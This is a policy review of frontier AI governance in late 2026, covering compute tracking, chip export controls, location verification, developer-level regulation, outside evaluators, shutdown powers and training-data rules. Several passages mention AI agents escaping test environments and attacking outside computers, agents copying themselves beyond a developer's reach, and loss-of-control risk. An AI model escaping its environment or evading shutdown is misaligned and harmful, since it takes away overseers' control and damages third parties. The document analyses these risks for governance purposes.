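Customer checks identify who is using a cloud provider's computing power. They follow banking's know-your-customer rules, which require a bank to find out who really controls an account. Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and since revoked, called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when those customers trained large models. Any one provider can do this without new technology, but Ansari rates the checks as near-term because providers have no good way to coordinate. A customer that one company turns away can therefore go to another or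 divide its work among several.

A register would record who has the capacity to train a large model, whether or not they are using it. The 2023 order came close to this by requiring reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast networking. That is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, so few sites would have qualified. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A more ambitious proposal would give each advanced chip an identity number and track it from the factory to its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023, which makes the proposal more feasible.

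Power use alone is an imprecise way to detect AI training. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, one tenant's space in a Malaysian data centre came to 68.4 megawatts. That is over 450 times BLOOM's average, so a similar run would not stand out in the building's electricity use. Frontier runs are far bigger, but a meter still can't distinguish them from climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm.

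### Export controls at the end of 2026

The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The controls are meant to deny computing power to a rival, so regulators learn nothing from them about an American company training a model at home. They matter here because they are the only hardware measure that has been enforced for years, and because in 2026 they began to cover computing power that Chinese companies rent as well as chips they buy.

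In January 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, loosened its policy, saying it would consider licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). Among other conditions, Chinese buyers had to check their customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). BIS then tightened its position on 31 May with guidance clarifying that companies with a Chinese parent need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

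Chinese companies could still rent chips in a third country without importing them. A rule that took effect on 19 November addresses this. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China or another restricted country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA.

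That threshold is low. Running at half their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about ten months to reach the EU's compute threshold and more than eight years to reach the American one. The rule therefore covers clusters much too small for a frontier training run, as well as those used only to run finished models. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

The supplier must keep records of the data centre's customer checks, and not asking about them is no defence. If the data centre withholds the information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Installed chips can also need new permission if their use changes.

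The rule adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the Commerce Department receives monthly reports listing the parties, destination, chip model and quantity. These reports give the department part of a chip register for those five countries without a law creating one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates as another destination that now needs licences.

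The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exporting model weights. Export-control law was nevertheless the basis for a suspension of Anthropic models in June 2026, so its use extends beyond hardware.

Congress may soon go further. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval leaders needed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would extend American limits on chipmaking machines to allied suppliers such as ASML. None of the three was law in early December. The defence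 act has passed every year for half a century, but the White House can still seek changes, and as of November it had worked on the bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

Assessments of how well the existing controls work disagree. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *Financial Times* investigation which found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months. If those chips averaged $30,000 each, there were about 33,000 of them, more than the 26,000 in the earlier example. Ansari also cites other assessments that describe diversion as small relative to the total. But even a small amount of diversion can supply one large cluster, and the bureau has few resources for detecting it. A bill passed by the Senate would pay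 informants 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### Checking where a chip is

The leading method for checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within four milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic also causes delays.

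A network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million to set up and run over several years, according to an estimate that Ansari quotes. The H100 chip already has the security features needed to work with the network.

Nvidia and other companies had argued that chip tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November, with its chief executive due before Congress, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which helps them prove the identity and location of their chips in government audits. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time. That is enough for about four runs of the size described above. The announcement weakens the argument that tracking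 can't be done, at least where the customer cooperates.

It is less clear how well the system would work with a customer who doesn't cooperate, since the software runs on the customer's own servers. Tom's Hardware reported that in the earlier, mostly voluntary version, Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave neither a start date for the new requirement nor the method auditors would use to verify a location. It adds that knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it, so both location checks and customer checks are needed.

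As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported chips, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Chip makers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

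### Hardware that could prove what it ran

Attestation would solve the harder problem of verifying what computation a chip performed. The manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its internal software has a valid signature, and it can then sign a statement about the program it has loaded. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature on that statement without seeing the program's data. Attestation is already useful to banks and other cloud customers because it lets them confirm that the cloud company can't read their information.

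A developer could in principle use the same technique to prove to a regulator that it kept a training run below 10^26 operations, or performed a particular safety test, without handing over the model. But Ansari reports that the versions on current GPUs cannot yet cover workloads spread over several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

Metering is a simpler idea. The H100 contains counters that record how many operations it performs. But they were designed for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware, so a regulator could rely on them only if it already trusted the owner. A tamper-resistant meter would require new chips. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to come into use. If work began now, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of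 2034.

In another approach under study, the developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals during training and record the data used between them. An inspector could later repeat a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check whether the results match, to test whether the declared run produced the declared model. Researchers do not yet have a protocol for this that is both efficient and provably secure.

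A treaty limiting training would depend most on these tools, but they are the least mature. Ansari proposes the standard used for nuclear material, that cheating should leave evidence, and does not think the tools have to be unbreakable. A state with a specialised laboratory could defeat the protections on one chip, but defeating them on thousands would be very expensive, and inspectors might find the traces.

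Timing may be the more serious problem, because governments can insist on new chip features only while a few companies in friendly countries make nearly all chips. China is spending heavily to end its dependence on those companies. In one of the game-theoretic models that Ansari cites, very strict export controls can speed up the growth of the rival's own chip industry. If today's controls have that effect, they would be undermining the hardware measures still in development.

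### Objections and replies

Privacy is the most obvious concern. A government that monitors computing could learn companies' plans, and a corrupt one could use a chip register to decide who gets to build AI. Sastry and colleagues raise both dangers, and their main safeguard is to exempt small-scale computing. One proposal in Ansari's review would have cloud providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. This protects ordinary users fairly well but does less for a start-up that wants to keep its training of a large model secret.

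The costs vary widely. It costs little to time signals, while the November rule obliges data centres around the world to investigate who owns their customers. Some of the burden falls on companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight note that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule and face immediate disruption unless they already have a separate approval. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, and the Match Act would put part of that revenue at risk.

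Legal authority is also in doubt, because export law was written for goods that cross borders, and renting a computer in Malaysia over the internet moves no goods. The November rule gets around this by attaching its conditions to the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly, according to Kasanmascheff (2026) in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Nvidia also supports writing the new rules into statute, which suggests that their present legal basis is open to challenge. Foreign governments object that if Washington could switch off chips remotely, every country that imports them would depend on its goodwill. Fleet Intelligence can't do this because Nvidia designed it only to monitor, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running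 worldwide*.

Critics also doubt that training will stay in large, visible clusters. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Milton Mueller, whom Ansari treats as the strongest sceptic, argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing, and that controlling it would mean controlling all such infrastructure. Training a 10-billion-parameter network on a trillion tokens still takes only about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. That gap could close, because dispersed training is improving and better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. Sastry and colleagues accept that each year makes AI somewhat harder to govern through compute. Their case is therefore stronger for the newest and largest models than for a dangerous ability that developers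 first reached several years earlier.

The hardest objection is that records of a training run won't show the ability a model gains from extra inference compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of overseeing models in use and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial service. Cloud providers are again natural candidates to do the monitoring, since they host much of this work too. But monitoring a popular model's stream of small requests intrudes much further on users' privacy than monitoring a training run, which is one long job for one identifiable customer. The readiness ratings also assume that the company running the model cooperates and that its users have limited skill. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

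## Regulating the developer, with outside evaluators

The companies that build frontier models change less from year to year than the models do, so Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, that the law should apply to the developer as a whole. Dean Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Under their approach, a company comes under oversight once its spending on AI passes a set amount. Its duties can then cover any of its risky activities, including those that have little to do with any one model.

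Under the laws in California, New York and Illinois, a company's finances also matter, but only if it has crossed the 10^26 threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text has no compute threshold. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

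### Why the company might be a better target

In autumn 2024 OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, although it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A test based on OpenAI's spending would have covered both models without anyone having to work out how much compute went into either.

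Counting compute also forces regulators to make choices that have little to do with risk. Training runs often fail partway and restart from a saved copy, so regulators have to decide whether the lost work counts. If models start to learn continuously while in use, ordinary use becomes training. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to discover a better network design, then train another model with that design using so much less compute that the rule wouldn't cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that legislatures could settle all these points, but that states would settle them differently.

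A developer can plan a single training run to finish just under a compute threshold, but it would be harder to hide a billion dollars of spending. A company could divide its research among subsidiaries, but the law can already treat related companies as one, as the common-control tests in banking regulation do. The attempt would also be obvious, because there are so few companies at the frontier. People would probably still argue about what counts as AI research. At a company the size of Google, the same chips and engineers may serve a general-purpose model one month and a search engine the next, and somebody would have to decide how to split the costs.

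Some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithm that makes training much cheaper, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own two models that are fairly safe on their own but could be dangerous together, such as a highly capable agent with no specialist knowledge of biological weapons and a weak model that has such knowledge. A rule that only requires testing each model separately would miss this danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a company that uses a powerful model internally to trade on financial markets. The danger there depends partly on the company's other software and its staff, and the company may never release the model.

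They compare AI developers with banks. Financial regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators can approve one product at a time, since a batch of pills that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does later. AI developers are closer to banks in this respect because they keep changing their models and attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards.

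Supervising the company also removes the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and update their models, so a law that requires a report with each new model has to say how large a change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it has found in the systems it is training, storing or running. The company would also disclose any decision it made between reports that was likely to bring a large gain in ability.

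They also advise against making a dangerous ability the trigger for regulation. A developer that takes on legal duties only after finding such an ability has a reason not to look for one.

### Capable developers with small budgets

Bommasani and colleagues warned in their 2025 report for California's governor that company-level tests can miss small developers with capable models. The size of this gap depends on where the threshold is set. At the 2024 estimate of about $70 million in chip rental for a run of 10^26 operations, a company could rent chips for a dozen such runs in a year and still spend less than $1 billion. Staff and experiments would take up part of that budget, but the company could still afford several runs. California would treat it as a frontier developer, but Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would not cover it.

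Jackson (2025) reports in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* that Bommasani and colleagues wanted regulators to consider risk evaluations and a model's "downstream footprint" (its effects once people use it) as well as size. These additional measures could cover a small developer, but they would also bring back some of the uncertainty that a spending test avoids, since a start-up can't know in advance how an evaluation will turn out.

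Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a version of the objection. They describe a future where models well behind the frontier can help many people make biological weapons, and they concede that supervising the largest companies might not be enough. They argue it would still be necessary, because the companies with the most advanced models will keep creating risks that others don't. If a manageable number of smaller firms were making the dangerous models, a separate set of company rules could cover them. If the ability had spread further, they admit to having no very good answer, though they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. Their argument is strong for a danger that appears first at the frontier, but much weaker once the same ability is widely available.

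A law can combine the two kinds of test, which Ball and Ramakrishnan call a sensible intermediate step. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026, does so. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the framework applies to a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. In California, a start-up that has raised several billion dollars but sells nothing would owe only the lighter duties of a small frontier developer, because it has no revenue. Under Anthropic's framework, its research budget would bring it fully within the rules if its models were large enough.

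A proposed California ballot measure would also regulate developers. In January, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described it as creating a state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", which the measure defines by their research activity in California and their scale.

### What evaluators check, and who pays them

Most of these proposals rely on outsiders to check what a developer reports about itself, which they can do through an audit or an evaluation. An audit checks whether the company has the controls it claims to have and follows its own rules, so a developer could pass one by following a weak safety framework. An evaluation tests what the models can do and whether the company has judged the risks correctly.

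The yearly audits in Illinois' SB 315 mainly check compliance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a briefing for California legislators, explains that auditors must describe any material departure from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. Anthropic's framework, which the briefing quotes at length, goes further by having evaluators who would examine the models, gather information about the safeguards and independently assess the most serious risks.

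The developer usually chooses and pays the evaluator, which gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. California's SB 813 tries to limit this problem. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows evaluators to accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report but doesn't stop a company from switching evaluators after an unfavourable one.

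Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. One remedy is for the state to assign each company an evaluator, which the company could still pay but not choose. Anthropic's framework suggests government funding, or a funding pool that evaluators could draw on without depending on any one developer.

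Assignment works only if the state has enough competent evaluators to assign. The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups told legislators that the market for AI audits was "virtually non-existent", with few agreed procedures or standards of conduct. They were opposing an audit bill and had reason to overstate the problem, but the committee's briefing described a similar one. According to the briefing, the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct audits and what standards they must apply. Requiring developers to hire evaluators would help create a market, though the first evaluations might be poor.

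### Access and publication

Evaluators also need sufficient access to a company's models. Jackson reports that METR had only "limited access" in a 2024 evaluation. An evaluator who can only query the public version of a model will learn little about the versions the company uses internally, or about what the model can do with its safeguards switched off.

Anthropic's framework would give evaluators the developer's latest risk report and system cards (documents that describe a model's tests and limits) without redactions, access to its most capable models, and reasonable answers to relevant questions. Illinois grants access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The furthest-reaching federal proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. According to Biometric Update's *Bill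 before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to hand over code, training data, model weights and details of the network's design on request. Government testers could then study a model much more closely, but there would be another place from which the weights could be stolen.

A similar choice is who publishes the findings. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator publishes a review of the developer's risk report, covering the quality of the report's analysis, whether the redactions are justified and any major claims the evaluator disputes. Evaluators must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish their concerns, including any about the company's conduct during the review. Illinois instead has the company publish a summary of the findings, and lets the attorney general and the state's emergency agency see the full report. A company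 that writes its own summary can choose which findings to emphasise, although the officials could compare it with the full report.

### California's laws on auditors

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. They regulate the people who check AI companies but do not require any company to be checked. The committee's briefing lists several earlier bills that lost their audit requirements before passing, among them SB 53, which once included a yearly independent audit.

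AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that AI companies use to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not take an audit if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Without that restriction, an auditor who hopes to work for the company can wait until the audit ends and then negotiate for a job.

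According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, auditors also may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The agency that runs the register can investigate complaints, remove an auditor and refer the case to the attorney general.

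SB 813 adds a voluntary qualification for auditors, who may apply to the state to become "independent verification organizations" if they can show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. They must employ people with enough technical skill and be independent of the companies they assess in both operations and management. Each must send the state a yearly report on its methods and any changes in its funding, but the report doesn't have to include the organisation's findings about any model.

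The version of the bill that the Assembly committee considered in July would have had a seven-member state commission write minimum and advanced standards for assessing AI systems. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field concerned. The final law has no commission and lets applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two verification organizations could assess the same model differently and reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule.

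Under SB 813, a company's main incentive to hire an outside evaluator is legal protection. If someone sues over harm that an AI model caused, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq's note, this could be a mitigating factor, but the exact meaning is unclear. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". It takes effect on 1 January, but the state initially had until 2028 to write the application rules.

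Newsom shortened that timetable nine days after signing the laws. His executive order gave the state until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. The order also asked for advice on placing evaluators inside developers' offices and on an emergency "kill switch". Newsom had earlier vetoed SB 1047, which included outside audits and a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of position to public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments and attacked other organisations' computers.

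### What the November 2026 report would add

The order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency wrote with the state's emergency office and outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Newsom presented the recommendations in Washington on 18 November. They would replace a voluntary system with a compulsory one and give the state new powers.

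The state would set standards for safety, security and transparency, and evaluators would turn them into tests, which would fill the gap in SB 813. Evaluators would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical competence. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency's account, adds that evaluators would have sufficient access to the models, assess them continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. The report also suggests that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents now, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

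It is less clear which companies the standards would cover. The governor's announcement, as reproduced in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to baseline standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties for major developers of advanced models. Legislators would have to settle this in a bill, and would then face the same choice between compute, revenue and research spending as in the earlier laws.

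The emergency shutdown is likely to be the most disputed recommendation. State officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect immediately. The developer could challenge it and ask a court to suspend it, but the model would stay off in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

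Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down. This matters for an AI agent that has copied itself or its tools onto another company's computers, because switching off the developer's servers might not stop it. A shutdown order would do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

The report would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop more capable AI with little or no human work. Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap it. Wiblin supports the plan in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The cap has to apply to the company because automated research consists of many separate tasks, such as writing code and running small experiments, and none of them needs to be a large training run. The total would be difficult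 to measure, because an engineer who asks a model to fix a bug in the training software is already using AI to develop AI, and the state would have to decide how much of that to count.

### Federal proposals compared

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of outside evaluation, which differ most in who evaluates a model and who can stop it. The table shows these differences alongside California's measures.

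| Measure | Outside evaluation | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary for companies; they may choose and pay the evaluator | Nobody gains a new power to do so | Law, with deadlines in 2027 for the main rules |
| California's November report | Compulsory, by evaluators that the state licenses and might assign | State officials, immediately, with court review afterwards | Recommendations that need legislation |
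| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Compulsory government testing above 10^26 operations, run by the Energy Department | The developer can't deploy a model until it shows compliance | Senate bill from 2025 |
| Obernolte-Trahan draft | Compulsory, twice a year, by federally licensed organisations | Federal officials can refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement | Discussion draft from June 2026 |
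| Anthropic's draft | Compulsory and periodic; companies may pay evaluators that register with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft, circulated to members of Congress |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill relies least on private evaluators. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, some of it classified, to look for risks such as loss of control, use by foreign adversaries and attacks on infrastructure. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reports that the department would also send Congress a yearly plan for federal oversight. Government testers don't depend on a developer for their next contract, which removes the problem that Saurous described. But the bill is still a model-based law, so it would not cover a capable model trained with less than 10^26 operations, and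 the energy secretary could change the definition only if Congress approved.

The draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is closer to California's approach. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organizations, set rules on their conflicts of interest and receive their results. These organizations would see unredacted records and judge whether a developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer followed it.

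House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a rival to Anthropic's draft, in summer 2026. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers Anthropic's draft "weaker", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### The argument over Anthropic's draft

Politico revealed Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, on 16 October 2026, and the company confirmed it the same day. A spokesperson presented it as the June framework written as legislation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security. Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", though he prefers the FRONTIER Act. Most of the dispute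 is about the limits the draft places on government.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for. Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the government may intervene, so setting them high limits the government's power to block models.

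Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading developers had disclosed caused billion-dollar damage or widespread deaths. The government might still have been able to act, because the test covers foreseeable harm, even if it hasn't happened yet. But officials would have had to show that an agent already attacking one company's computers could soon cause damage on that scale.

The draft also differs from what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in June. In an essay that the Assembly committee quotes, he compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse their release if they do not meet high safety standards. Under the draft, failing to meet a standard would not be enough to keep a model off the market, and officials would have to show that it posed an imminent danger.

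The Commerce Department would also need an order from the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to halt a model. No other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Anthropic has a direct interest in that restriction, because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The public has an interest in it too, because a shutdown can cut off millions of users and a government could threaten one to punish a company it dislikes.

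Going to court first, as in Anthropic's version, would delay a shutdown. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but that period would start only when they had completed their assessment, and the court case would come after that. The public would bear the risk while officials prepared their case. California's November report puts the shutdown before the court case, so a mistaken shutdown would harm the developer and its customers until a judge lifted it. If the danger really is imminent, California's approach seems safer, provided that a court can review the decision quickly.

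The other main objection is preemption. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and critical incident reporting. That would affect much of SB 53, the audits in Illinois and a large part of what California proposed a month later. The reported list does not mention emergency shutdowns, so it is unclear whether a state could still order one.

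Anthropic argued in June that states should keep "full authority to legislate" unless there was a strong federal law. The draft is consistent with that position if the law it would create is strong enough. Technology groups want a single national rule because they find differing state requirements burdensome, while Democrats in Congress have largely resisted weakening the state laws. Replacing state audits with federal evaluations might improve oversight in the many states that have no audits, but California would be worse off if its legislature enacted the November recommendations.

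### Congress and California after the election

Congress returned after the November midterm elections with these proposals still competing. In early November, Baker Botts described Anthropic's text as an early, private draft. The clearest movement since then has been on the chip export bills that leaders may attach to the annual defence act. Wiblin has heard in Washington that overriding state AI laws is "basically off the table" before the new Congress begins in January. He expects it to remain difficult after that because voters are hostile to AI. He is campaigning for California's plan and doesn't name his sources, so his report is weaker evidence than a vote or a published timetable. He also thinks Congress does not yet have the votes to pass strong safety rules over a presidential veto.

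The new Congress will include Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. He won Nancy Pelosi's former seat and has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation, according to CalMatters. The executive branch is considering another approach, in which developers would belong to an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a federal supervisor. Companies could appeal the body's decisions to the supervisor and then to a federal court, according to Lawfare. Critics worry that the industry would control the body.

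California may act sooner. Its legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers when he takes office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom has asked Congress to adopt the state's framework or treat it as a minimum. Wiblin expects a court challenge to be the more serious threat to the plan.

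## Rules on training data

Rules on training data apply to the material a model learns from, before there is a model for outside evaluators to test. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that a smaller model with the right dataset can match a larger one, and so rejects the idea that the models with the most compute create most of the risk. If that is correct, governments might do better to watch datasets than training runs.

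People want rules on training data for different reasons. Some want developers to disclose what they trained on. Authors, artists and people whose personal details are online want control over how developers use that material, or payment for it. Biosecurity researchers want to keep the most hazardous knowledge out of models. A rule that achieves one of these aims may do nothing for the others. For example, a developer could list a collection of virology papers in a public summary, pay every publisher for it, and still train a model that helps someone make a virus more dangerous. Removing all the virology would not stop a developer from training on pirated novels.

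### Data as a policy lever

Most work on data rules has focused on direct harm to consumers and creators. In *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) ask how governments could also use data to monitor and restrain the most capable models. They concentrate on five mechanisms aimed at different points in the supply chain.

Data producers could plant a "canary token" in their data, a string of characters that appears nowhere else. If a model can complete the string, its developer very probably trained it on that data. Developers would filter out malicious content, and they and data vendors would report their datasets to the government. Vendors would also check who their customers are, much as the proposals for cloud providers would require. The fifth mechanism is better security for valuable datasets and for the software that generates them.

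Data is harder to control than chips, however, because any number of developers can copy and use the same dataset at once. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that developers can increasingly produce synthetic data (training material generated by software, often by another AI model) without outsiders knowing. Their proposals look strongest for data that is scarce, expensive to produce and still held by few organisations, and weakest for ordinary web text, which many already hold.

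### Public summaries in the EU and California

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for this summary, intended as a "common minimal baseline". California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics.

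| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of generative AI systems that have been available to Californians since January 2022 |
| Sources | Main datasets, plus the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content (fewer for small companies) | Sources or owners of the datasets |
| Amount of data | Broad bands | General ranges |
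| Copyright | Steps to respect opt-outs | Whether the datasets include protected works, and whether the developer bought or licensed them |
| Personal data | Whether the provider trained on data from its users | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| Start date | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market | 1 January 2026 |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | None in AB 2013 itself |

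The EU form is meant partly to help people enforce copyright and data protection law, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. A newspaper might discover that a developer scraped its website heavily, but a novelist will usually learn much less, because neither law requires a list of individual works. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok trained on one of her drawings. The summary may include a dataset's name and the period when the developer collected it, but she would then have to search the dataset herself, if it is public.

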